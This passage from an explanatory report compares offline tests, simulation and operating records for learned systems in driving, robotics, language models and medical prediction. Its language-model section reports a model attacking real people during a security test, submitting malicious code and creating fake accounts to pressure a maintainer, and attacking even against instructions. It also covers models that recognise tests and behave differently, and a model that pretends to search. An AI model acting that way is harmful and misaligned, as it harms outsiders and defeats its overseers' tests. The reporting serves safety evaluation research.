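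With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If brightness averages 100 in training with a standard deviation of 10, an image with a brightness of 130 has D = 3. The developer picks a threshold that, say, 5% of normal recordings exceed, and the monitor raises an alarm above it. About 5% of similar inputs will then cause false alarms, and a failure may not cause an alarm at all.

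*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five detectors of this general kind on π0.5, a learned robot policy. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors scored 0.54 to 0.64 on familiar tasks and 0.55 to 0.70 on new ones. On a real robot, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.63 to 0.78.

These scores are low partly because unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and familiar ones can precede a failure. In *LaWanle*, for example, cars were closer to the human path when a failed turn began to go wrong than during uneventful turns. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds that detectors that judge each input separately can miss failures caused by several related errors over time. Its monitor, Sentinel, also checks whether a robot's successive actions are consistent.

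### Predicting misbehaviour

Other monitors try to predict the failure itself. SelfOracle, from Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, uses unfamiliar images as a warning that a car will soon crash or leave the road:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on images from normal driving.
2. Measure the average squared difference between each image and its rebuilt version. It is usually larger for unfamiliar scenes.
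3. Fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving.
4. Set the threshold at θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the fitted cumulative distribution and ε is the acceptable false-alarm rate.
5. While the car drives, average the error over the last few images and raise an alarm if it exceeds θ.

The statistical promise again concerns only false alarms in normal conditions, and it depends on how well the gamma curve fits.

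The team let three steering networks drive in a simulator, in normal conditions and with added darkness, rain, snow or fog. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. To count as a correct prediction, an alarm had to occur in a window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The best-known version of SelfOracle, with a variational autoencoder, gave these results:

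| Chosen ε | Failures predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 5.2% | 0.2% |

An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows. A false-alarm rate of 4.6% therefore means about 55 false alarms per hour of normal driving, and 0.2% means two or three.

Predictions remained useful up to six seconds ahead. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues warn that this may be because the bad weather in their test built up gradually, which gave the monitor an early signal.

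*Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) compares SelfOracle with later methods that need access to the steering network. One of these, ThirdEye, uses heat maps of the image regions that most affect the steering. It scores the maps by their average, their change between frames, or how poorly an autoencoder reconstructs them. Other methods measure disagreement between separate networks or repeated runs, as Aich and colleagues' offline score does.

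Across eight versions, the F3 score ranged from 66 to 94 out of 100, and the time per prediction from 2.5 to 263 milliseconds. F3 gives much more weight to catching failures than to avoiding false alarms, so a monitor that catches every failure scores 91 even if half of its alarms are false.

### Conformal prediction of rule violations

A rule such as "stay in the lane" can be expressed as a margin that is positive while the car obeys the rule and negative when the car breaks it. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about whole runs that also defines such margins. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) predict whether a run will break a rule. They allow for prediction errors with conformal prediction, the method Geng and colleagues use to bound perception errors. In the simplest form, a developer takes N recorded runs that were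 not used to train the predictor, predicts each run's final margin from a fixed time in the run, and subtracts the true margin from the prediction. As before, the bound c is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, in the sorted list of differences. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted margin is less than c.

With 199 runs and δ = 5%, c is the 190th smallest difference. Suppose c is 0.45 m. Subtracting it from a predicted margin of 0.60 m leaves 0.15 m, so there is no alarm. A predicted margin of 0.40 m is smaller than c, so it triggers an alarm.

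If new runs come from the same source as the recorded ones, the true margin is no smaller than the predicted margin minus c in at least 95% of them. At most 5% of all runs can therefore break the rule without an alarm. The monitor can still miss more than 5% of the violations. If only one run in 1,000 breaks the rule, a monitor that never raises an alarm stays within the 5% limit but misses every violation.

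To limit the share of violations the monitor misses, a developer has to calibrate it on runs that ended in a violation. Guaranteeing that it misses at most 5% requires at least 19 such runs. At one violation per 1,000 hours, collecting them takes about 19,000 hours of operation, unless a simulator can produce realistic ones. Neither guarantee limits false alarms, and a poor predictor makes c large, which causes many of them.

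The 5% risk also applies to a single prediction time. If the monitor makes 20 predictions per run and the total risk must stay at 5%, each prediction can have a risk of only 0.25%, which requires at least 399 recorded runs. Geng and colleagues' Mountain Car test measured whether conformal bounds held, not how many failures a monitor caught. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) extends the method to conditions that differ from those in the recorded runs.

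### When an alarm changes the run

Offline and online results differ again when developers tune a monitor on recordings. SelfOracle's images came from cars that the networks steered, so they showed the states that this steering led to, but no alarm ever changed what a car did. Pek and Althoff measured their false-alarm rate on a human's driving.

In operation, a false alarm may make the car brake, and the driver behind may then brake or change lanes. The monitor then receives inputs from a situation that the recordings may not contain. When the fallback returns control to the network, the network may start from an unfamiliar state and trigger another alarm. Nesti and colleagues warn that repeatedly switching between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) therefore recommends measuring false alarms and detection times on closed-loop runs where possible.

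In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for a walking robot both offline and during operation. A network estimates whether a balancing controller could return the robot to a steady standing position within three seconds. If the estimate is unfavorable or too uncertain, the balancing controller takes over. Offline, the monitor identified 96% of recoverable states, and 96% of the states it classed as recoverable really were.

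The team then simulated 4,096 walks per setting. They pushed the robot for up to 0.3 seconds and used both a normal walking controller and one degraded by sensor noise and blackouts:

| Walking controller | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
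| Degraded | 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the normal controller, the monitor predicted every fall, but with the longest pushes it prevented only about a quarter of them. With the degraded controller and no pushes, it prevented 70% of falls but raised an alarm in 93% of runs. Only 35% of runs would have ended in a fall without the monitor, so it interrupted at least 58% of runs unnecessarily. The offline scores could not have predicted either result, because the results depend on how well the balancing controller works and how often the walking controller gets into trouble.

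Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMonitor*, report trials on a real robot that packed reels. In 40 trials, their camera-based monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 and made no false recovery attempts. With so few trials, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 96%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 7% per trial.

### A budget for misses and false alarms

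A developer can combine these rates into an estimate of harm. Let h be the number of hazards per hour, d the share that the monitor catches, f the number of false alarms per hour, and q the chance that a false alarm causes harm. If every hazard that the monitor misses causes harm and the fallback averts all the others, then

harm per hour = h(1 − d) + fq

Suppose hazards occur once per 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 90% of them. It also raises a false alarm every 10 hours, and 1 in 10,000 false alarms causes harm. Missed hazards then cause 0.0001 harms per hour and false alarms cause 0.00001, for a total of 0.00011, compared with 0.001 without a monitor. If the 90% came from recordings and the monitor catches only 60% in operation, the total is 0.00041, almost four times the estimate.

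| Hypothetical case | From hazards | From false alarms | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 90% caught | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |
| 60% caught | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 0.00041 |
| 90% caught, fallback works in 87% of those cases | 0.00022 | 0.00001 | 0.00023 |
| 90% caught, 55 false alarms per hour | 0.0001 | 0.0055 | 0.0056 |

The 87% is RoboMonitor's recovery rate on the real robot (13 of 15). The 55 false alarms are SelfOracle's at its looser setting. With 55 false alarms, the car would be more than five times as dangerous as one without a monitor. The break-even point is 9 false alarms per hour.

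One false alarm every 10 hours is a demanding target. With three-second windows, it allows one false alarm per 12,000 windows, about 1/24 of SelfOracle's rate at its stricter setting. The result also depends heavily on q. A brief slowdown like those in Pek and Althoff's study is probably much less dangerous than a full stop on a motorway.

### Late alarms, missing fallbacks and shared faults

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act. With the longest pushes, Feng and colleagues' monitor predicted a fall with high confidence an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. RoboMonitor takes almost 0.2 seconds to process its images, which would use up about a third of that time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats detection without a timely response as diagnosis, not protection. It recommends that developers also report failed handovers, unnecessary interventions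 and how often a fallback was available.

Sometimes there is no safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. In one of the ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found, even an immediate turn came too late, so an alarm would not have helped.

Once a fallback has taken over, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If a car brakes and nothing hits it, the alarm may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. A missed hazard may also go unnoticed if luck prevents an accident. To address this, Pek and Althoff examined every check from one drive by hand. A developer can also repeat the same run in a simulator with the monitor switched off, but how far the result can be trusted depends on how accurate the simulator is.

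A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the component it checks. Suppose it catches 90% of ordinary hazards, but 30% of all hazards come from a camera fault that also prevents the monitor from detecting them. It then catches only 0.7 × 90% = 63% of all hazards. Onboard reachability has the same weakness, because an obstacle the sensors miss is absent from both the intended plan and the safety check.

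*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate learned components are prone to related faults, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. *GURU* (2026) reports a similar lesson from nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault shared by identical copies. Nesti and colleagues also run the monitor and the backup controller in a separate part of the computer, so a crash or cyberattack on the network's side does not stop them.

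Even a good monitor does not show that a system was safe to deploy. It can reduce the harm from a hazard, but only after the hazard has occurred on the road. A lack of alarms is also weak evidence of safety. If hazards occur once per 1,000 hours on average and the monitor catches 60% of them, the chance of no justified alarm in the first 1,000 hours is e^(−0.6), or 55%. A whole fleet accumulates hours faster, but it also exposes more people to the system.

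Simplex and onboard reachability can support a decision to deploy, because engineers can prove before launch that the fallback and the switching rule are safe. The proof holds whatever the learned component does, as long as the assumptions about the road are correct. On ice, a car might brake at only 1 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² assumed for a dry road, and stopping from 50 km/h would then take about 101 m. A monitor using the dry-road figure would approve a gap of 28 m.

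## Does the gap appear outside driving?

Offline results have also overstated performance for robot arms, language models and medical predictions. In each field, a component's output can change its later inputs or the results used to judge it. This feedback explains only some of the differences between offline and online results. Others arise because the two tests used different tasks or conditions, or because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

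| Case | What closes the loop | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Each movement changes the next camera image | Feedback, and partly different lighting |
| Language model on a long task | Earlier mistakes stay in the model's input | Feedback |
| Language model in a conversation | Earlier replies stay in the model's input | Feedback or misread instructions (disputed) |
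| Web agent | Each click changes the page | Different tasks |
| Safety test of a language model | Earlier replies and actions | Possibly recognition of the test |
| Medical prediction | The prediction changes the treatment | Feedback through the patient's outcome |

### Robot arms

A robot arm that learns from demonstrations works much like a steering network. A person moves the arm by remote control, and a network learns to predict the person's movements from camera images. Developers save many versions of the network during training and often keep the one with the lowest validation loss, which is the prediction error on demonstrations not used for training.

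Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, tested this rule in simulation, on tasks such as lifting a cube or placing a nut on a rod. They ran every saved version 50 times. Versions chosen by validation loss succeeded 10 to 100% less often than the best version. Luck may explain some of this shortfall. If 40 versions all had a true success rate of 50%, the luckiest would succeed in about 65% of its runs, and a typical one would look 23% worse. Luck can't explain the largest shortfalls unless even the best version hardly ever succeeded.

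Results on real robots are similar. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites SIMPLER, a comparison of six versions of a Google robot's control network on three kinds of task. Error on recorded actions had an average correlation of only 0.31 with real success, while simulation with images matched to the real scene reached 0.92. Some offline scores predict real success much better. SoftOPC, which measures how well a model separates actions in successful attempts from other recorded actions, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success across 15 models. Those models' success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, which makes them easier to rank than models of similar quality.

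#### An arm that never starts

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared offline scores with results from 930 trials on a real arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball placed alongside two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of network on 12 to 200 demonstrations and measured how far their planned movements were from a person's in 25 other demonstrations. Cowling trained some versions of one network, Diffusion Policy, on recordings that left out the pause before the person began to move.

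| Network | Rank correlation between offline error and success | Correlation expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Trials in which the arm never moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | 47% |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | 96% |

Networks trained on more demonstrations have smaller errors and succeed more often, and this alone would produce correlations about as strong as the measured ones. Among networks trained on the same number of demonstrations, Cowling found no reliable relationship between error and success.

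Ranking the networks by offline error gave almost the reverse of their order by success rate. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. Part of this reversal arises because Cowling calculated the error over 24 future steps for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT, and errors grow further into the future. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both plan 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. In the trials where the arm started moving, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% and π0.5 in 73%.

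The arm never starts because of feedback, although no error builds up. In a recording, the person soon moves the arm whatever the network outputs, so the network is wrong in only a few frames. During the pause before that, keeping still is correct. On the robot, keeping the arm still produces nearly the same image, so the network outputs the same thing again. The car in Spencer and colleagues' example, which keeps braking because it has just braked, has the same problem. Trimming the pause from the training recordings raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70.

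Lighting explains some of the failures too. Cowling recorded the demonstrations at about 500 lux and ran the trials at 117 to 394 lux. In a separate test, untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 trials in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. It still failed to start in most of the brighter trials, so lighting doesn't explain all the failures. All of this evidence comes from one task on one robot arm.

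The type of offline score also matters. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted demonstration, not how good its final movement is. During training, this loss rose two- to fivefold, while movement error stayed about level or fell by up to 29%. A developer who kept the version with the lowest loss would have stopped every run a tenth of the way through training.

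Once the arm had started, offline error was informative about success. For SmolVLA, the rank correlation between the two in those trials was −0.81. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports that counting errors only at moments critical to the task also improves the correlation with success. This score can still misjudge a network that completes the task in a way no demonstrator used, much as distance from a human's path can misjudge a safe driving plan.

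#### Generated video instead of a robot

A learned simulator generates video of what a robot's actions would do. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used one to estimate the success rates of six robot policies over 90 sessions each, with a language model judging the videos. The estimates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real success rates.

For each session, the simulator received the first camera image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy did not respond to the generated images as it would in a closed loop. The matched sessions suggest that the actions came from the real trials. If so, the policy had already chosen them in response to what the robot saw. The result would then show that the simulator predicts the effects of actions well, but not that it can replace real trials for a new policy.

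### Language models that read their own output

A language model's input includes its own earlier replies, so a mistake can affect everything that follows. Even without this feedback, small differences in accuracy matter in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p and one error ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, a tenfold difference that doesn't show in a short test where the two models score 99 and 99.9.

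In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models long tasks, along with the plan and the knowledge needed to complete them. The models made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes, so errors compounded as they do in driving. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% per step until its first mistake and 5% afterwards. Over 100 steps it would make about 2.5 mistakes on average, but a test that always supplied a correct history would predict 1.

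Larger models were no less prone to this effect, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it. Many newer models do this, so the effect is probably weaker now than in models that answer at once. Sinha and colleagues' results date from 2025, so they do not show how much of the effect remains in models from late 2026.

#### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task. The models received either complete instructions in one message or the same information spread over a simulated conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average in the conversations (35% in one of the paper's figures). The models lost some ability, but most of the drop came from less reliable results. Laban and Hayashi conclude that when a model takes a wrong turn in a conversation, it does not recover.

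Liu, Zhu and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). They argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants, and report that a method aimed at this problem reduces the drop considerably. The original comparison cannot settle the dispute because it both splits the instructions into pieces and adds the model's earlier replies to its input. Replacing those replies with good ones while still giving the instructions in pieces would show how much of the drop comes from feedback.

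In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (May 2026) wrote that even leading models still did worse in conversations than when given complete instructions in a single message. They trained smaller models to give the same answers in a conversation as they would to the single message. These models then reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance, so the drop is not an unavoidable result of longer conversations.

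#### Agents on live websites

A web agent is a language model that clicks and types on websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, gave such agents 300 tasks on 136 live sites and had people judge the results. The agents succeeded far less often than in earlier results on the WebVoyager benchmark, and many did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

This shows that the earlier scores were too optimistic, but not that feedback was the reason. WebVoyager also let agents act on live websites, so both tests were closed-loop. The difference comes from the tasks and how the testers judged success.

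*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran the 300 tasks with 12 language models and two kinds of agent software. The best combination, GPT-5 with SeeAct, succeeded on 42.3% of them. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this figure doesn't show how well current agents perform.

### Models that recognise a test

A steering network outputs the same angle for the same image on a test computer and in a car. Similarly, a language model cannot distinguish a test from real use if the text is identical. But test questions usually differ from real requests, and the model may detect the difference. It can then behave well in the test and differently in use, even if none of its errors compound.

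In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how easy tests are to recognise. They showed complete records of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 98.9 to 100% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

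A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested while it works. In 1.2 to 26.8% of runs testing whether it would deceive or cheat, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

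#### An attack during a security test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on security exercises in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

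During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as part of the simulation. To examine this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted the task with simulated tools and a summary of the model's earlier work (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

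Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm. A test of direct questions could therefore pass a model that fails during the task. The questions and the task started from the same summary, so this difference can arise without the model drifting into an unfamiliar situation.

The team then ran eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other models did so in 8% of runs or less, and two of them, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did.

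Models that recognise the test could bias these figures in either direction. A model may hold back because it suspects that its behaviour is being tested, or it may attack more readily than it would attack real people because it believes its targets are simulated. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overestimate the rate for real systems.

Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that its alignment might be under test. Anthropic's newer models considered this far more often and attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. The experiment measured both recognition and attacks, but not how the same models would have acted if they had not recognised the test.

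#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by testing new models on real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a conversation with an older model, remove the last reply and everything after it, and have the new model reply instead. They count how often it misbehaves. The new model's replies do not affect any later message, so the check is open loop, like replaying a driving log to a new steering network.

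The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. On all three of its measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised a test, the replayed conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods tracked.

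For GPT-5.4, the predictions were about as accurate overall as simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was also optimistic. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations of GPT-5.4 using its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, the team compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun with its replies in conversations it had begun itself, which contain its own induced states. If the test setup had otherwise matched real use perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The 21-fold error therefore came mainly from differences in the setup, not from the older model's earlier replies. This suggests that feedback had a modest effect on misbehaviour in ordinary chats. It may matter more for agents,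 whose actions change files and other systems.

For programming agents, the team used another language model to imitate the tools. A GPT-5.4-based judge then compared pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs at first. Once the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool results, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

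Even a realistic replay can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

### Predictions that change the patient's treatment

When doctors act on a prediction, they may change the outcome later used to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that does not offer ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If a model puts patients with a stem-cell transplant in this group, more of them may die because they do not receive the treatment. Their deaths then seem to confirm the prediction. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital has no new results from these patients to show it.

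van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, address the case where a model is accurate and still does harm. An invented example shows how this can happen. A hospital treats two groups of 100 patients, and a model correctly predicts that 80% of group A and 30% of group B will survive with treatment. The hospital then stops treating patients with a predicted survival below 40%, and only 10% of group B survive without treatment.

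| | Before the hospital uses the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Survivors in group B | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| All survivors | 110 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Discrimination score | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.75 to 0.85 because the hospital has made the groups more different, even though 20 more patients die.

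Comparing predicted with actual survival rates would reveal a change in group B, since the model predicted 30% and only 10% survived. But the comparison would not show that the missing treatment was the cause. If the developer retrains the model on the new data, it will predict 10% for group B, which will be correct as long as the hospital withholds the treatment.

Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without extra care. If the warnings lead doctors to prevent half of these cases, only 20 patients deteriorate, and the share of correct warnings falls from 40% to 20%. A model can therefore appear to perform worse in operation than on old records even when it helps patients.

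*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes another case, in which the prediction changes how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. For example, a prediction of death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. Nobody can then learn from this patient whether the treatment would have worked. Runtime monitors create the same difficulty when a fallback takes over and hides what the network would have done.

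In driving, letting the network steer usually exposes failures that did not appear in tests on recordings, but the records a hospital collects while using a model can hide the harm the model causes. To detect that harm, the hospital could choose at random which patients' doctors see the predictions and compare survival in the two groups. In the example above, about 45% of patients would survive with the model and 55% without it.

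## How can offline tests, simulation and operating records be combined?

Offline tests take little effort to run, and a failure is a reason to investigate the network, but a pass is only weak evidence that it is safe. In Ul Haq and colleagues' experiment, the networks failed online in 97% of the cases they had failed offline, but also in 77% of the cases they had passed offline. The researchers also looked for conditions that would make the online test unnecessary, but found no rule reliable enough to use.

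Closed-loop simulation includes the feedback that an offline test leaves out, but its results depend on how realistic the simulator is. Operating records come from real roads, but they accumulate slowly, and the public bears the risk while the developer collects them. To combine these sources, a developer has to measure how far the results of offline tests and simulation differ from the operating records.

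### How closely does a simulated car match a real one?

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (*Mind the Gap!*, 2021) compared simulated and real driving with the Donkey Car, the radio-controlled car they later used to replicate Ul Haq and colleagues' study. They trained three kinds of steering network, each once on simulator laps and once on real-track laps. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road. The researchers then corrupted the camera images in 19 ways at five strengths. For each kind of network, they ran one lap per combination in each environment, which gave 285 matched pairs.

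Each failure was graded by how early the car left the road and whether it recovered. The grade was the same in 58% of pairs of simulator and real-track runs, worse on the real track in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%. The overall failure rates were close, at 69% in the simulator and 72% on the track, even though many individual cases differed. Of 86 combinations that succeeded in the simulator, 25 failed on the real track.

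The simulator was sometimes the harder test. The team also used images they had altered specifically to mislead the network. In 16 of 36 pairs of simulator and track tests with these images, the failure was worse in the simulator, and in none was it worse on the track. Even on normal laps, the simulated and real cars followed measurably different paths, although the distributions of their steering angles did not differ significantly. Comparing steering angles alone would therefore have made the simulator look more faithful than it was.

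The simulator could still help decide which real tests to run. The team measured how uncertain each network was during its simulated laps and selected the successful combinations with above-median uncertainty. This selection would have cut the real tests from 86 to 42 and found 21 of the 25 failures. The other four were among the 44 skipped tests, a failure rate of one in eleven.

The study used different networks in the two environments, so some of the disagreement may come from their training. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) avoided this problem by putting the same driving systems through every test. It compared real driving of a small car with three substitutes: pure simulation, a real car that moved but received simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, in which software added virtual obstacles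 to the real car's sensor data.

One driving system used a depth sensor to find obstacles and a separate planner to steer around them. The other was a single steering network that had learned from real camera images. On an easy course neither system failed in any setup, but the harder tests gave these results:

| Failed runs | Real car | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
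|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate planner, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Steering network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Steering network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

For the steering network, pure simulation gave the wrong result in both scenarios. The difference looks modest in the totals alone, with five failures in eight simulated runs and three in eight real ones.

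To find the cause of the planner's failures, the team gave it the exact positions of the obstacles. The real and simulated cars then both completed all eight runs, so the failures came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy. The simulated car also turned left too sharply, with a turning radius 45% too small. Using a real car removed that error, but the steering network still failed every run on the hard course when its camera images were simulated. Mixed reality matched the real results each time, but each test had only three to eight runs. It needs a real car, a track and a motion-tracking system, so thousands of runs would be expensive.

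Researchers seldom check whether a system that passes or fails a test in simulation would get the same result in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported pass/fail rates or how often a human had to take over. Only 61 studies combined measurements of more than one kind, such as image quality and driving behaviour.

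More realistic images do not guarantee more accurate test verdicts, because they may not change how the car behaves. A small timing error, however, can determine whether the car stops just before an obstacle or just after hitting it. The survey therefore recommends matched simulated and real runs, with a full table of where their verdicts agree and differ. Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence, since both may contain the same error.

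### How many trials show that failures are rare?

Suppose a system fails in a share p of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, after a clean record:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. One failure in n trials raises this upper limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

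Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to road deaths in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016; quoted in Smith, 2018, *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*). To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Rates of less severe outcomes can be tested with far less driving. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

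The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the driving that the claim is about. A developer who deliberately tests difficult situations has to weight the results. If situations of type i make up a share wᵢ of real driving and the system fails in a share fᵢ of them, its overall failure rate is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ

Suppose half of the test scenarios have heavy rain and the other half are dry, and the car fails in 4% of the rainy ones and 0.1% of the dry ones. Its average failure rate over the tests is about 2%. If only 5% of real driving is in heavy rain, its failure rate on the road is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%.

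#### What robotaxi records can show

The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. They were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 95%. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

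If 55 fewer crashes is a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes and Waymo had about 3. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% due to chance alone, even if the human figure is exact. This is still strong evidence of a large reduction on the roads where the cars drove.

Waymo's operating record is weaker evidence about deaths, because the comparison combines fatal crashes with serious injuries. The fleet has driven almost as many miles as the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's example, but their calculation also assumes that the system does not change, and Waymo has updated its software many times. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the record does not cover other roads.

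### Faults that appeared on the road

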